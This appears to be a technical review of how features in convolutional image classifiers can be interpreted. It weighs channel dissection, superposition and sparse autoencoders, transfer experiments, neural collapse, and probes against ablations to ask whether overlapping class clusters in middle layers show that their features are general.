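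For each channel, the method finds the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed. It enlarges the channel's feature map to the size of the image and marks the region M above this threshold. It then compares M with the region L that people have labelled with a concept:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The sums run over the images, and IoU stands for intersection over union. A channel counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is generous, because two equally large regions have an IoU of 0.04 when only about 8% of each lies inside the other.

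In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the first two convolutional layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth. The third and fourth layers were intermediate, and their channels were harder to label. People who looked at a channel's strongest responses accepted the automatic label for 54% of the interpretable channels in layer 3, 59% in layer 4 and 71% in layer 5. The labels can also be ambiguous. For one channel in layer 4 of a network trained on scenes, the automatic label was "chequered", but a human annotator chose "windows".

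Some channels respond to more than one concept. In a late middle layer of GoogLeNet, one channel responded to both horses and dogs, and another to both white ellipsoids and jets. The first could be a detector for four-legged animals, but the second is harder to explain as a single concept.

#### A wheel detector as evidence for a class

A channel for wheels isn't specific to any class, but it is still evidence for each class that has wheels. Suppose that 50 of ImageNet's 1000 classes have wheels, and that the channel is active for 90% of the images in those classes and 2% of the others. If all classes are equally common, the probability of "ambulance" after the channel becomes active is

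0.9 / (50 · 0.9 + 950 · 0.02) = 0.9 / 64 ≈ 0.014

Activity in the wheel channel raises the probability of "ambulance" from 0.001 to about 0.014, and raises the probability of every other wheeled class by the same factor. A few more shared channels, such as ones for a white body or for writing, could narrow the choice to one class.

Zhou and colleagues found channels that several classes depend on in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Removing a channel that responded to wheels made the network worse at recognizing several classes for which wheels are important. Removing another, which responded to trade signs on a white background, mainly harmed recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. In the network for scenes, channels that matched a concept well tended to spread their contribution over many classes.

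A single channel can therefore be general and still contain information about specific classes, as the wheel channel does for each of the many classes that share it. This is one reason a linear probe can identify classes in a layer with few or no class detectors.

### More features than channels

Counting channels assumes that each one represents a single feature, but many channels are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes as the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons.

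Suppose a layer has two channels and three classes, each with its own feature:

| Class | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

Each channel responds to two of the three classes, so its selectivity index is only 1/3. Yet a linear classifier can use the layer's responses to tell all three classes apart. The disadvantage is interference, because an image with the features of both A and B would produce the same response as C. This is a small problem if the features rarely occur together, so superposition is most useful for rare features.

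Superposition is one possible cause of polysemantic channels, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes it from polysemanticity itself. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites evidence that polysemantic units can also arise by accident, because of noise or a penalty during training. Whatever the cause, a count of class-selective channels can miss class-specific features that are spread over several channels. This error may grow with depth, because the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) increases in later layers, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

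Still, individual channels match human concepts much better than random combinations of channels do, even if they don't show all the features in a layer. When Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of them, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The mixing was a rotation, so it lost no information, and a network adjusted to match it would give the same outputs.

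#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features behind polysemantic channels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations x at one position of the grid from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at a time:

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) · d_i

Here b is a constant vector, f_i(x) is the strength of feature i, and d_i is the combination of channels that represents it. The list usually contains several times as many features as the layer has channels.

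Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the network's first five layers. An earlier study, *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, had found channels there for boundaries, curves, eyes and even very small heads. One channel responded to curves in two quite different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still combined both. When Gorton allowed fewer features to be active, the combined feature became weaker and the other two stronger. Gorton also found detectors for curve orientations that no single channel covered.

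Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied the next five layers, which are middle layers. The autoencoders had 16 times as many features as channels and used 32 features at a time. In the second and third of the five layers, many features responded to animals in a certain pose or position, such as facing left. Others responded to colours or to parts of animals. The fourth and fifth layers also had features for particular kinds of dog.

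Bozoukov traced how some of these features are connected. Two features for animals facing left and right fed into one for animal faces in the next layer, which contributed to features for dog legs and for dogs with fluffy white fur. If these examples are typical, the middle layers contain both features that many classes share and some that are close to class-specific. But Bozoukov selected the examples and did not count how many features are of each kind. Such a count would depend on the size of the autoencoder and on how many features may be active at once.

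Two newer studies applied the method to the last layers of image classifiers. *SALVE* (2025) searched the pooled output of a ResNet-18 for features with a consistently strong average response to one class. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studied the final stage of a convolutional network that identifies aircraft models. Several features corresponded to recognizable aircraft parts, while others remained polysemantic. Sharma also suppressed selected features and measured how each class's score changed.

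Bozoukov did not test whether removing a dog feature from InceptionV1's middle layers makes the network worse at recognizing that kind of dog. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, says a causal test like this is necessary before a feature can be treated as more than a plausible interpretation.

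## General features in the sense of usefulness for other tasks

A channel that responds to wheels helps a network recognize many of ImageNet's classes, but it may or may not help with classes the network never trained on. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) defines features learned on task A as general to the extent that they are useful for another task B. Measuring generality in this sense requires a second task, so the overlap of the training classes can't establish it alone. Generality is also relative under this definition, because features may be useful for one new task and not another.

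Researchers test transfer mainly by copying a network's first layers and training new layers above them, or by training a linear probe for the new classes on a frozen layer. The two tests can give different results. Edge detectors in the first layer are a good basis for almost any image classifier, but a linear probe on them performs poorly because the classes aren't yet linearly separable.

### Copying layers between two halves of ImageNet

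Yosinski and colleagues randomly divided ImageNet's 1000 classes into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each. They trained a network similar to AlexNet, with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, on each half. They then copied the first n layers of the network trained on A into a new network, gave the remaining layers random weights and trained the new network on B. They tried every n from 1 to 7, both with the copied layers frozen and with all layers continuing to learn (fine-tuning).

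If the frozen version does worse than a network trained entirely on B, the copied features may be too specific to A. To check for other causes, the researchers added a control in which they copied the first n layers from a network trained on B, froze them and retrained the upper layers on B. These features suit the task, so any loss of accuracy in the control must have a different cause.

| Last frozen layer | Layers copied from the same half (control) | Layers copied from the other half | Main cause of the loss in transfer |
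|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No loss | Almost no loss | – |
| 3 | Some loss | Slight loss | Broken co-adaptation |
| 4 or 5 | Largest loss | Clear loss | Broken co-adaptation |
| 6 or 7 | Little or no loss | Clear loss | Specialisation |

Co-adaptation means neighbouring layers adjust to each other during training. When the lower layers are frozen, training new upper layers doesn't always restore this fit. Fine-tuning the copied layers eliminated the drop in performance in the control.

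Without the control, the whole drop at layers 3 to 5 would have looked like specialisation. The result is good evidence that the middle layers are fairly general, and it doesn't involve clusters. However, it applies to similar tasks. ImageNet has 13 classes from the cat family, for example, so each random half contained six or seven of them. By layer 7, transfer between random halves lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points, from a base of 62.5%. When Yosinski and colleagues instead put 551 man-made classes in one half and 449 natural ones in the other, the drop was about 25 points, and it grew faster with depth. They report no control for this second split, so it is harder to say how much of the drop in its middle layers was due to specialisation.

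Networks that started with layers from the other half and then had all their layers fine-tuned on B were unexpectedly more accurate than networks trained only on B, by 1.6 points on average and by 2.1 points when at least five layers were copied. Control networks trained for just as long showed no similar gain. Even layers that are fairly specific when frozen can therefore be a useful starting point. Each network took nine and a half days to train, so there were few runs at each depth, and small differences between neighbouring layers are uncertain.

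### Testing an object classifier on scenes

A linear probe avoids co-adaptation because it doesn't retrain several upper layers. In 2018, *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* compared probes trained to recognize scenes from Places on AlexNets that had learned their features in different ways. Its figures for networks trained with labels and for random weights come from earlier work.

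| Convolutional layer | Trained on ImageNet's labels | Trained on Places' labels | Trained on ImageNet without labels | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7% | 22.1% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| 2 | 34.8% | 35.1% | 30.8% | 20.3% |
| 3 | 38.4% | 40.2% | 37.0% | 19.8% |
| 4 | 39.4% | 43.3% | 37.5% | 19.1% |
| 5 | 38.7% | 44.6% | 33.1% | 17.5% |

For the network trained on ImageNet's labels, accuracy on scenes fell by 0.7 points from layer 4 to layer 5, while accuracy on ImageNet's classes kept rising. The fall is too small to show where the network becomes specialised.

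The network trained on Places is a better comparison because it shows how accurate the same architecture can be at each layer when its features are learned for scenes. Its lead over the ImageNet network grew from zero at layer 1 to 1.8 points at layer 3, 3.9 at layer 4 and 5.9 at layer 5. Specialisation therefore seems to begin in the middle layers and increase gradually. It is also modest, since the ImageNet network's fifth layer still reached 87% of the Places network's accuracy.

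A decline near the output doesn't require class labels either. The network trained without them learned to predict clusters of its own features, and it lost 4.4 points between layers 4 and 5, perhaps because its last layer had specialised in those clusters.

### The tunnel effect

On small data sets, the loss of transfer can be much larger and start much earlier. Masarczyk and colleagues (2023) divide networks into an extractor and the tunnel that follows it. In their VGG-19 for CIFAR-10, the tunnel consists of the layers after the seventh. The boundary between the two parts can be quite arbitrary, since it depends on how much of the network's final accuracy a probe must reach. In a ResNet-34, the boundary is at layer 20 if the threshold is 95% and at layer 29 if it is 98%.

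One measure of compression is the number of directions in which the activation vectors have at least a thousandth of the variance they have in the direction where they vary most. In the tunnel of the VGG-19, this number fell to about ten, the number of classes.

They then trained probes on the frozen networks to recognize ten classes from CIFAR-100. The best layer was usually the last one before the tunnel. Beyond it, accuracy on the new classes dropped along with the number of directions. Classifying CIFAR-10 images doesn't require distinguishing apples from pears, for example, and compression can remove this difference while keeping the ten training classes easy to tell apart.

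Layer 7 of VGG-19 is in the third of its five convolutional stages, so transfer in this network gets worse within the middle layers, and we can't treat them all as equally general. In networks trained on more of CIFAR-100's classes, the tunnel starts later, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 also declined later. In fully connected networks, adding layers lengthened the tunnel but not the extractor.

### When the tunnel appears

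CIFAR images are tiny, and the data sets have few classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether the effect also occurs under other conditions. They trained 64 networks, mostly on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and used 8,604 probes to measure accuracy on the training classes and on eight other data sets per network. Their main score is

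retained accuracy = 100 · (accuracy at the second-last layer / accuracy at the best layer)

where both accuracies are for new data. A score of 100% means there is no tunnel. Averaged over the eight data sets, 39 of the 64 networks retained less than 80%, but four retained at least 95%.

Several comparisons changed one factor while keeping the others the same:

| Change | Retained accuracy before | Retained accuracy after |
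|---|---|---|
| Adding augmentation (cropping and mirroring) | 64% | 78% |
| Removing max pooling from the first two stages, for small images | 65% | 84% |
| Increasing a VGG network from 11 to 17 layers | 89% | 69% |

The length of the tunnel also depended on image size. In a 17-layer VGG network, the tunnel covered layers 9 to 16 with images of 32 × 32 pixels, but only layers 13 to 16 with images of 224 × 224. Averaged over all the comparisons, higher resolution had only a small effect on retained accuracy, but a larger effect on a score that combines accuracy on the training classes with accuracy on new data.

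To separate the effect of the number of classes from that of the number of images, Harun and colleagues trained on 10,000 images divided into 10, 50 or 100 classes. More classes greatly weakened the tunnel. Changing the number of images per class while keeping 100 classes had much less effect. Masarczyk and colleagues had varied the number of classes and the number of images together on CIFAR-100, so these results are stronger evidence that the variety of classes is responsible.

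The same study shows that a probe's accuracy on the training classes poorly predicts where transfer starts to decline. In the 17-layer network for small images, the probe didn't reach 95% of its final accuracy until layer 14, but accuracy on new data had been falling since layer 9.

Most of the eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had a weak one. Harun and colleagues therefore revised the hypothesis, proposing that the extractor becomes longer as the training images become more diverse and may take up the whole network. This is compatible with Jia and colleagues' bird experiment, in which ResNet-50's last stage gave the best predictions for species from another data set.

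Harun and colleagues also disagree with Masarczyk and colleagues about whether the tunnel learns anything task-specific. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on one half of CIFAR-10's classes and then the other, and found that swapping the tunnels from before and after training on the second half did not hurt performance. Harun and colleagues tried the same with a ResNet-18 and two halves of ImageNet-100. At the lower resolution, accuracy on the first half fell from 64% to 38% when they replaced the earlier tunnel with the later one.

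### Losses that separate classes more and transfer less

Networks can also differ in class separation because of the loss they train with. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet with each of nine losses or added penalties. They measured class separation in the pooled vectors before the final layer as

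R² = 1 − (mean distance within classes / mean distance between all images)

using cosine distance. R² is about 0 if the classes are thoroughly mixed and 1 if each shrinks to a single direction. Linear probes on the same vectors then tested transfer to eight other data sets, including CIFAR-100 and a collection of car models:

| Loss | Class separation (R²) | Accuracy on ImageNet | Probe on CIFAR-100 | Probe on car models |
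|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.35 | 77.0% | 76.9% | 60.3% |
| Label smoothing | 0.42 | 77.6% | 75.2% | 54.8% |
| Cosine softmax | 0.64 | 77.9% | 71.3% | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 0.85 | 77.2% | 56.3% | 15.3% |

Label smoothing trains the network to give slightly less confident answers, and cosine softmax computes the scores from the directions of vectors alone. Across the loss functions, greater class separation tended to accompany lower average transfer accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

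The losses differ in other ways as well, so the researchers also compared networks trained with the same loss, cosine softmax, at different temperatures. The temperature scales the scores before they are converted to probabilities. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but increased class separation (R²) from 0.63 to 0.77 and reduced transfer accuracy on car models from 39% to 26%.

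Greater class separation can help if the new task has the same classes as the original one. When Kornblith and colleagues trained a new classifier for ImageNet's 1000 classes on only 40,000 images, features with greater separation did better. A slight increase in separation also helped on a data set of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are ImageNet classes.

This result is weak evidence about middle layers, because the choice of loss hardly changed them. Using linear CKA, Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained with different losses arranged the images similarly in most layers and differed consistently only from about block 13 of 16 onward. Block 13 is the end of stage 3, so the differences are almost entirely in stage 4 and its pooled vectors. Fine-tuning, which changes these late layers considerably, nearly erased the differences in transfer, with average accuracy between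 85.1% and 86.4% for all nine losses.

### Controlling collapse

Two studies from 2025 changed how strongly networks compress their classes. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) strengthened the compression by starting training with very small class scores, which has the same effect as a high softmax temperature. All classes then begin with nearly equal probabilities, and the network must enlarge its scores to reduce the loss. It enlarges them mainly along a few directions, which come to dominate the activations.

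They measured how far accuracy on new data at the last layer fell below that of the best layer, as a share of the best:

| Network and training data | Ordinary training | Small initial scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | 5% | 50% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 5% | 22% |

Diverse training images therefore don't guarantee that the last layers transfer well. The same architecture can have a weak or a strong tunnel on the same images, depending on how training begins.

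Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, tried to prevent compression in most of the network while encouraging it near the output. They added a penalty to the loss that pushes each activation vector away from its nearest neighbour in the batch:

penalty = −(1/N) Σ_i log (distance from vector i to its nearest neighbour)

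The vectors are first scaled to length 1, so the network can't lower the penalty just by making all its activations larger. Above this part, called the encoder, they placed two layers with fixed weights that promote neural collapse.

In a VGG17 trained on ImageNet-100, probes for new classes had an average error of 42% on the encoder and 66% on the collapsed layers above it, compared with 50% for an ordinary VGG17. The encoder's improvement over an ordinary network was much smaller in a ResNet18 (from 49.4% to 47.7%) and absent in a small vision transformer.

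Much of the improvement in VGG17 came from replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation, which rescales groups of channels within each image instead of using statistics from a whole batch. With batch normalisation, the encoder's error was 52%. This encoder transferred slightly worse than the ordinary VGG17 even though it was less collapsed, with a score of 1.40 against 0.77 (separation fuzziness divided by the number of classes), so less collapse alone was not enough to improve transfer.

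Transfer can also mean recognizing the same classes in altered images. Uselis and Oh (*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, 2025) trained linear classifiers on frozen layers using images with changed colours, added noise or a different mix of groups. In ResNets, the best intermediate layer beat the second-last layer by 1.6 to 16.8 percentage points on four data sets. In vision transformers, the difference was −0.2 to 1.3 points on three data sets. Choosing the best of several layers somewhat favours the intermediate ones, but is unlikely to explain a gain of 16.8 points. Odonnat and colleagues report a similar pattern in vision transformers. The best layer for a probe was earlier when the new data differed more from the training data.

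### Whether overlap predicts transfer

Whether a layer with overlapping class clusters is useful for another task depends on which classes overlap. If the new task's classes overlap, transfer is usually poor. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on a ResNet34 trained on ImageNet. After each residual block, the researchers computed the collapse score for CIFAR-10's classes and trained a linear probe to recognize those classes. The probe's accuracy rose almost linearly as the classes clustered more tightly. Tighter clusters of the new classes also went with better transfer across different networks, including ResNets, DenseNets and MobileNetV2. This is expected because a linear classifier can easily separate tight, distant clusters.

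The usual argument about middle layers concerns the training classes, and for these the relationship between class separation and transfer changes direction across layers. Over the first four layers of the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, accuracy on scenes rose from 23% to 39% as the training classes became easier to separate. In a tunnel, the training classes continue to separate but transfer gets worse. The training classes can therefore overlap heavily in a layer that hasn't yet developed useful features and overlap little in a layer that has lost them.

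A single correlation across all layers does not show this change. In the VGG17 that Harun and colleagues studied in 2025, the correlation between the degree of collapse and transfer accuracy was −0.60 across layers and four new data sets. A straight line would explain only 36% (0.60²) of the variation in transfer accuracy.

Kornblith and colleagues compared the second-last layers of otherwise similar networks and found that overlap between the training classes can predict transfer well. The relationship is less reliable when the networks differ more. Li and colleagues found that networks with more varied features within the training classes transferred better, but only up to a point. None of these studies varied overlap in the middle layers alone and measured transfer from those layers.

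A theoretical argument also suggests that separating classes can help transfer. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) measures collapse by comparing the variance within two classes with the distance between their means, and argues that collapse can extend to new classes. According to the review *Neural Collapse* (2022), collapse on the training data leads to small errors on new classes, even with few labelled images, if the old and new classes come from the same distribution and there are enough training classes with enough images each. ImageNet's classes and car models may not come from the same distribution. The theory is therefore compatible with the poor transfer of highly separated features, but it rules out the claim that separation always harms transfer.

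### Pixels and random weights

Class overlap does not imply general features, and raw pixels are the simplest counterexample. ImageNet's classes are almost completely mixed in the pixels. No training has made the pixels specific to any class, so any classification task counts as a new task. But Cohen and colleagues' capacity measurements showed that pixels are a poor basis for a linear classifier.

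On Places, a linear probe on the fifth layer of an AlexNet with random weights reached 17.5%, less than half the accuracy of the network trained on ImageNet. When Yosinski and colleagues froze three or more random layers and trained the rest, accuracy was close to chance. The low accuracy may partly reflect a training problem, since the network with three random layers failed to converge. The probe results don't have this problem, because a linear probe's loss is convex.

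The claim that middle layers hold general features implies that training has made new tasks easier to learn from them. The fourth layer of the ImageNet-trained AlexNet meets this standard for scenes, with an accuracy of 39% compared with 19% for random weights. Pixels are general only in the weaker sense that they contain all the information in the image, so a new network can learn any image classification task from them. In the copying experiment, they correspond to copying no layers, which by definition causes no loss of accuracy.

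## Does overlap show that features are general?

The argument from overlapping clusters to general features looks like a single step, but it contains four:

1. A plot or score shows that the classes really overlap in a layer.
2. If the clusters overlap, the layer does not distinguish the classes.
3. If the layer does not distinguish the classes, none of its features is specific to a class.
4. Features that are not specific to a class are general.

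Only the first step holds up well, and only when it rests on more than a plot.

### Whether the overlap is real

In ImageNet networks, the evidence for overlap comes from neighbourhood purity and capacity, which both rise mainly in the last layers. A two-dimensional plot is much weaker evidence, since projection can make separate classes look mixed. The form of the vectors matters too, as flattened and max-pooled vectors gave different results for Jia and colleagues' birds. Whether classes overlap therefore depends on the kind of vector and the distance used. Once researchers fix both, they can establish overlap by computing a score on the full vectors of new images and comparing it with the score for shuffled labels.

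### Whether overlapping classes are indistinguishable

Linear probes tend to be more accurate in layers where the classes overlap less, as they were in Majhi's networks. If a layer shows heavy overlap, it is reasonable to expect a probe to do worse there than in a later layer with well-separated clusters.

But a linear probe may still do well when clusters overlap, because a single informative coordinate can separate two classes almost perfectly while a thousand noise coordinates keep their clusters mixed. Ordinary networks behave similarly. A linear probe at the end of ResNet-50's middle layers correctly classified about half of new ImageNet images. The second step is therefore false as a general rule.

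*Do ResNets Route?* (2026) used a different kind of measurement and found both overlap and class structure. It examined which combinations of residual blocks matter most for each of 10,000 ImageNet images. When it kept about the top 13% of combinations for each image, the average overlap was 87% in ResNet-18 and 89% in ResNet-34, so most images rely on a common core of combinations. Yet images of the same class shared more combinations than images of different classes, and this difference almost vanished when the labels were shuffled.

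### Whether a mixed layer can have class-specific features

The argument seems to work only because "does not distinguish" changes its meaning between the second step and the third. The third step is valid if the phrase means that the layer contains no information about the classes. Such a layer can't have a channel that responds only to tennis balls, because a classifier could recognize tennis balls from that channel alone. But the second step shows only that the clusters overlap, which doesn't mean that class information is missing. The clusters can be mixed even if one channel among 512 is perfectly selective.

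A causal study of ResNet-50 suggests that the middle layers of real networks contain class-specific structure. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured each channel's contribution, meaning how much it raises or lowers the score of the predicted class. They then used a sparse autoencoder to group channels that tend to contribute together. These groups matched single ImageNet classes better than groups based on activations did, particularly in the middle layers. Part of this match may come from the later layers, because the method calculates contributions backwards from the predicted class.

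Removing the channels is a more direct test. For the class "black widow", Melander and colleagues removed the 2% of channels with the largest weights in the two best-matching groups. Accuracy fell sharply for black widows but hardly changed for other classes. Across all 1000 classes, removal became much more effective between blocks 6 and 7, both in the middle layers. But the comparison class was chosen at random, so we can't tell whether a channel group for black widows also helps classify other spiders.

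### Whether features that are not class-specific are general

Good evidence that many middle-layer features are both shared between classes and useful for other tasks comes from transfer experiments, such as those in which Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from one network into another. Sharing alone doesn't show that features are useful for other tasks. Raw pixels, for example, aren't specific to any class, but they are a poor basis for a linear classifier.

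A feature can also be useful for every class in the training task but of little use outside it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on artificial images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. Some networks learned to classify the images by shape, others by texture or colour. Hermann and Lampinen then trained linear probes on the upper layers to predict all three properties.

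Training made the property a network had to classify easier for probes to read, unless they could already read it perfectly. It made the other two properties harder to read than in an untrained network, though probes still did better than chance. In such a task, an outline detector might help classify all seven shapes without being specific to any of them, but it would help little in telling textures apart. Whether a feature is general therefore depends on whether it also helps with a second task, which the fourth step doesn't consider.

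### What overlap does show

Even if all of these objections hold, overlapping clusters in a layer still show that class is not yet the main factor determining the distances between images there. This weaker conclusion is enough for some purposes.

- **Nearest-neighbour search.** A user who wants more photographs of the same class should avoid such a layer. For the birds, nearest neighbours gave the right species far more often at the end of ResNet-50 than in its middle layers. A middle layer may still be good for finding images that are similar in other ways.
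- **Unsupervised clustering.** An algorithm that looks for dense groups won't recover the classes, though it may find broader groups, such as the animals and artefacts in ResNet-152.
- **Distance-based outlier detection.** Some methods flag an image if it is far from the centre of every class. These centres mean little when the classes are spread through each other. Other methods only check whether an image is far from all training images, which doesn't require separate classes. Frosst and colleagues even found that networks trained to mix their classes were better at detecting unfamiliar images.

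The conclusion applies only to the distance measure used. If a user gives more weight to the directions in which classes differ, the same layer may then suit all three purposes.

### Present in a layer, but not necessarily used

A successful probe shows that a label is readable in a layer, but the rest of the network may ignore it. This is easiest to see in the final linear layer. We can split its input h into a part h₁ that affects the class scores and a part h₂ that the weight matrix W turns into zero:

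W h = W h₁ + W h₂ = W h₁

Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) use this split in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* to study information that the output doesn't reflect. A probe trained on h can use information in h₂ even though changing h₂ can't alter the network's output. ResNet-50's final layer has 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs, so h₂ has at least 1,048 dimensions. No single matrix describes all the layers after a middle layer, but those layers can discard information in a similar way.

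Untrained networks clearly show that a feature can be present in a layer without the network using it. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, a probe could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, which had not learned to use colour.

A weak probe result also does not prove that a layer's activations are irrelevant to the task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions affected the answer, even though probes read the count from them poorly. In the last layers, probes read the count accurately from activations at these positions, but those activations no longer affected the answer.

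Even if the network uses a label, it may not use the direction the probe found. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can be equally accurate while relying on different directions. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) identifies one reason a probe can find a direction the network doesn't use. In a finite sample, such a direction will correlate slightly with the label by chance. Ordinary least squares divides a direction's covariance with the label by the variance along that direction, so it can give a large weight to a direction in which the activations hardly vary. In the paper's experiments, these probes predicted the label well, but changing the activations along their directions did not have the expected effect. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, mostly found directions that did have the expected effect.

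### The 2020 ablation study

To find out whether a network uses something, researchers have to change it and watch the output. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues did this while tracking class overlap in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020). Their introduction reports that removing parts of a network made classes overlap, which caused misclassifications, but the detailed results support a narrower claim.

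Meyes and colleagues trained a network separately on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes. The network had three convolutional layers with 64 filters each, two fully connected layers and an output layer. They removed a random half of the units in one layer and measured the change in accuracy for each class, averaged over 100 random selections. They also reduced each layer's activations to two dimensions with UMAP and calculated neighbourhood purity in the plot, using six neighbours.

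In the network for Japanese characters, removing half of the first layer's filters lowered accuracy by 30.9 percentage points for class 1 but by only 0.4 points for class 2. Most of the newly misclassified images belonged to class 1, and in the output layer they no longer formed separate clusters. But purity hardly changed in the hidden layers.

The overlap matched the errors only in the output layer, where the two are almost the same thing. That layer places images by their class scores, so an image with a high score for the wrong class will usually lie among images of that class. The result doesn't show that overlap in a hidden layer causes errors. If anything, it shows that a network can start misclassifying almost a third of a class's images without a visible change in hidden-layer overlap. The reverse happened with class 2, whose images no longer formed a single cluster in the plot even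 though the network recognized them almost as well as before.

These measurements come from a small network and from two-dimensional plots, which could hide changes in the full space. Other papers also report uneven damage across classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* found that removing 10 or 25% of the filters in a convolutional layer of VGG-19 harmed performance on some classes much more than on others and improved it on a few. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that removing units selective for a category made a network worse at that category and better at the rest.

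### Removing a direction instead of a channel

If information is spread over many channels, researchers can remove a direction from the activations. Suppose a linear probe for cats and dogs has the weight vector w, scaled to length 1. Subtracting the part of the activation vector h that lies along w gives

h′ = h − (w · h) w

The probe can no longer separate the classes, because w · h′ is 0 for every image. A new probe might still separate them along another direction, so *Amnesic Probing* (2020), a study of language models, repeats the procedure until no linear probe succeeds. It then checks whether the model has become worse at its task.

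Removing any direction can do damage, so the test needs a comparison with removing random directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random removal did more harm than the repeated procedure in two of three cases. It did not do more harm than two more precise methods. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that the repeated procedure can fail, because a probe may rely on features that only accompany the concept.

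Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, applied such methods to two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, using two data sets with misleading cues. In one, Waterbirds, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land, so a network can learn to rely on the background.

They tried to remove the cue's influence at one layer and then measured two things. A probe on the second-last layer tested whether the cue was still readable. The remaining influence was the distance between the network's output and its output for the same image without the cue, where 1 means no improvement and 0 means that the cue no longer matters. These are averages over both networks and data sets:

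| Intervention | Probe accuracy for the cue | Remaining influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 1.00 |
| Erase the cue's linear direction at its location | 50.9% | 0.28 |
| Erase the cue's linear direction everywhere | 50.4% | 0.27 |
| Replace the activations at its location with those from the image without the cue | 55.2% | 0.19 |

Chance is 50%, so erasing the direction made the cue practically unreadable to a linear probe, yet more than a quarter of the cue's influence remained. Replacing the activations left the cue slightly more readable than erasing the direction did, but removed more of its influence. The network must therefore have used information about the cue that a linear probe couldn't detect.

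Similarly, if removing the direction that separates cats from dogs in a middle layer hardly changes the output, the network may still be using a nonlinear form of the same information. But Wang and Lu removed directions for backgrounds and accompanying objects, not for the classes themselves, so their experiment doesn't show how strongly a network depends on linear class information in its middle layers.

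### A t-SNE plot with mixed cats and dogs

Hoyt and Owen published t-SNE plots in which cats and dogs form one cloud in the middle layers of a VGG network. The network had 13 convolutional and two fully connected layers and was trained on CIFAR-10. Cats and dogs remained closely connected even in the first fully connected layer, and separated clearly only in the output.

Linear probes on the same network may have distinguished many cats from dogs in a layer where the plot shows them connected. The probes' test accuracy across all ten classes levelled off by the eighth convolutional layer, and the complete network reached 93.6%. A classifier that recognized the other eight classes perfectly but guessed between cats and dogs would reach 90%. If the probe at the eighth layer came close to 93.6%, it must have told many cats from dogs.

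The plot shows that t-SNE placed many cats near dogs with these settings. Many cats therefore probably have dogs among their neighbours in the data that the algorithm received. Hoyt and Owen first reduced each layer to its 50 main principal components, so the plot could not show a difference outside those 50 directions. We cannot conclude from the plot alone that the layer lacks information about the two classes, that it has no cat or dog features, or that its features would help with other tasks.

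Four further measurements would decide between these readings:

| Measurement | Comparison | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood purity for cats and dogs, using full vectors of new images, both flattened and pooled | Shuffled labels, which give about 0.5 | Whether the two classes really overlap |
| A linear probe for cats against dogs, tested on new images | The same probe on an untrained network | Whether the label is easy to read, and whether training made it so |
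| Removing the cat–dog direction from the layer and counting how often the network then confuses the two | Removing random directions | Whether later layers use this information |
| Probes for classes from another data set | Other layers and an untrained network | Whether the features are general |

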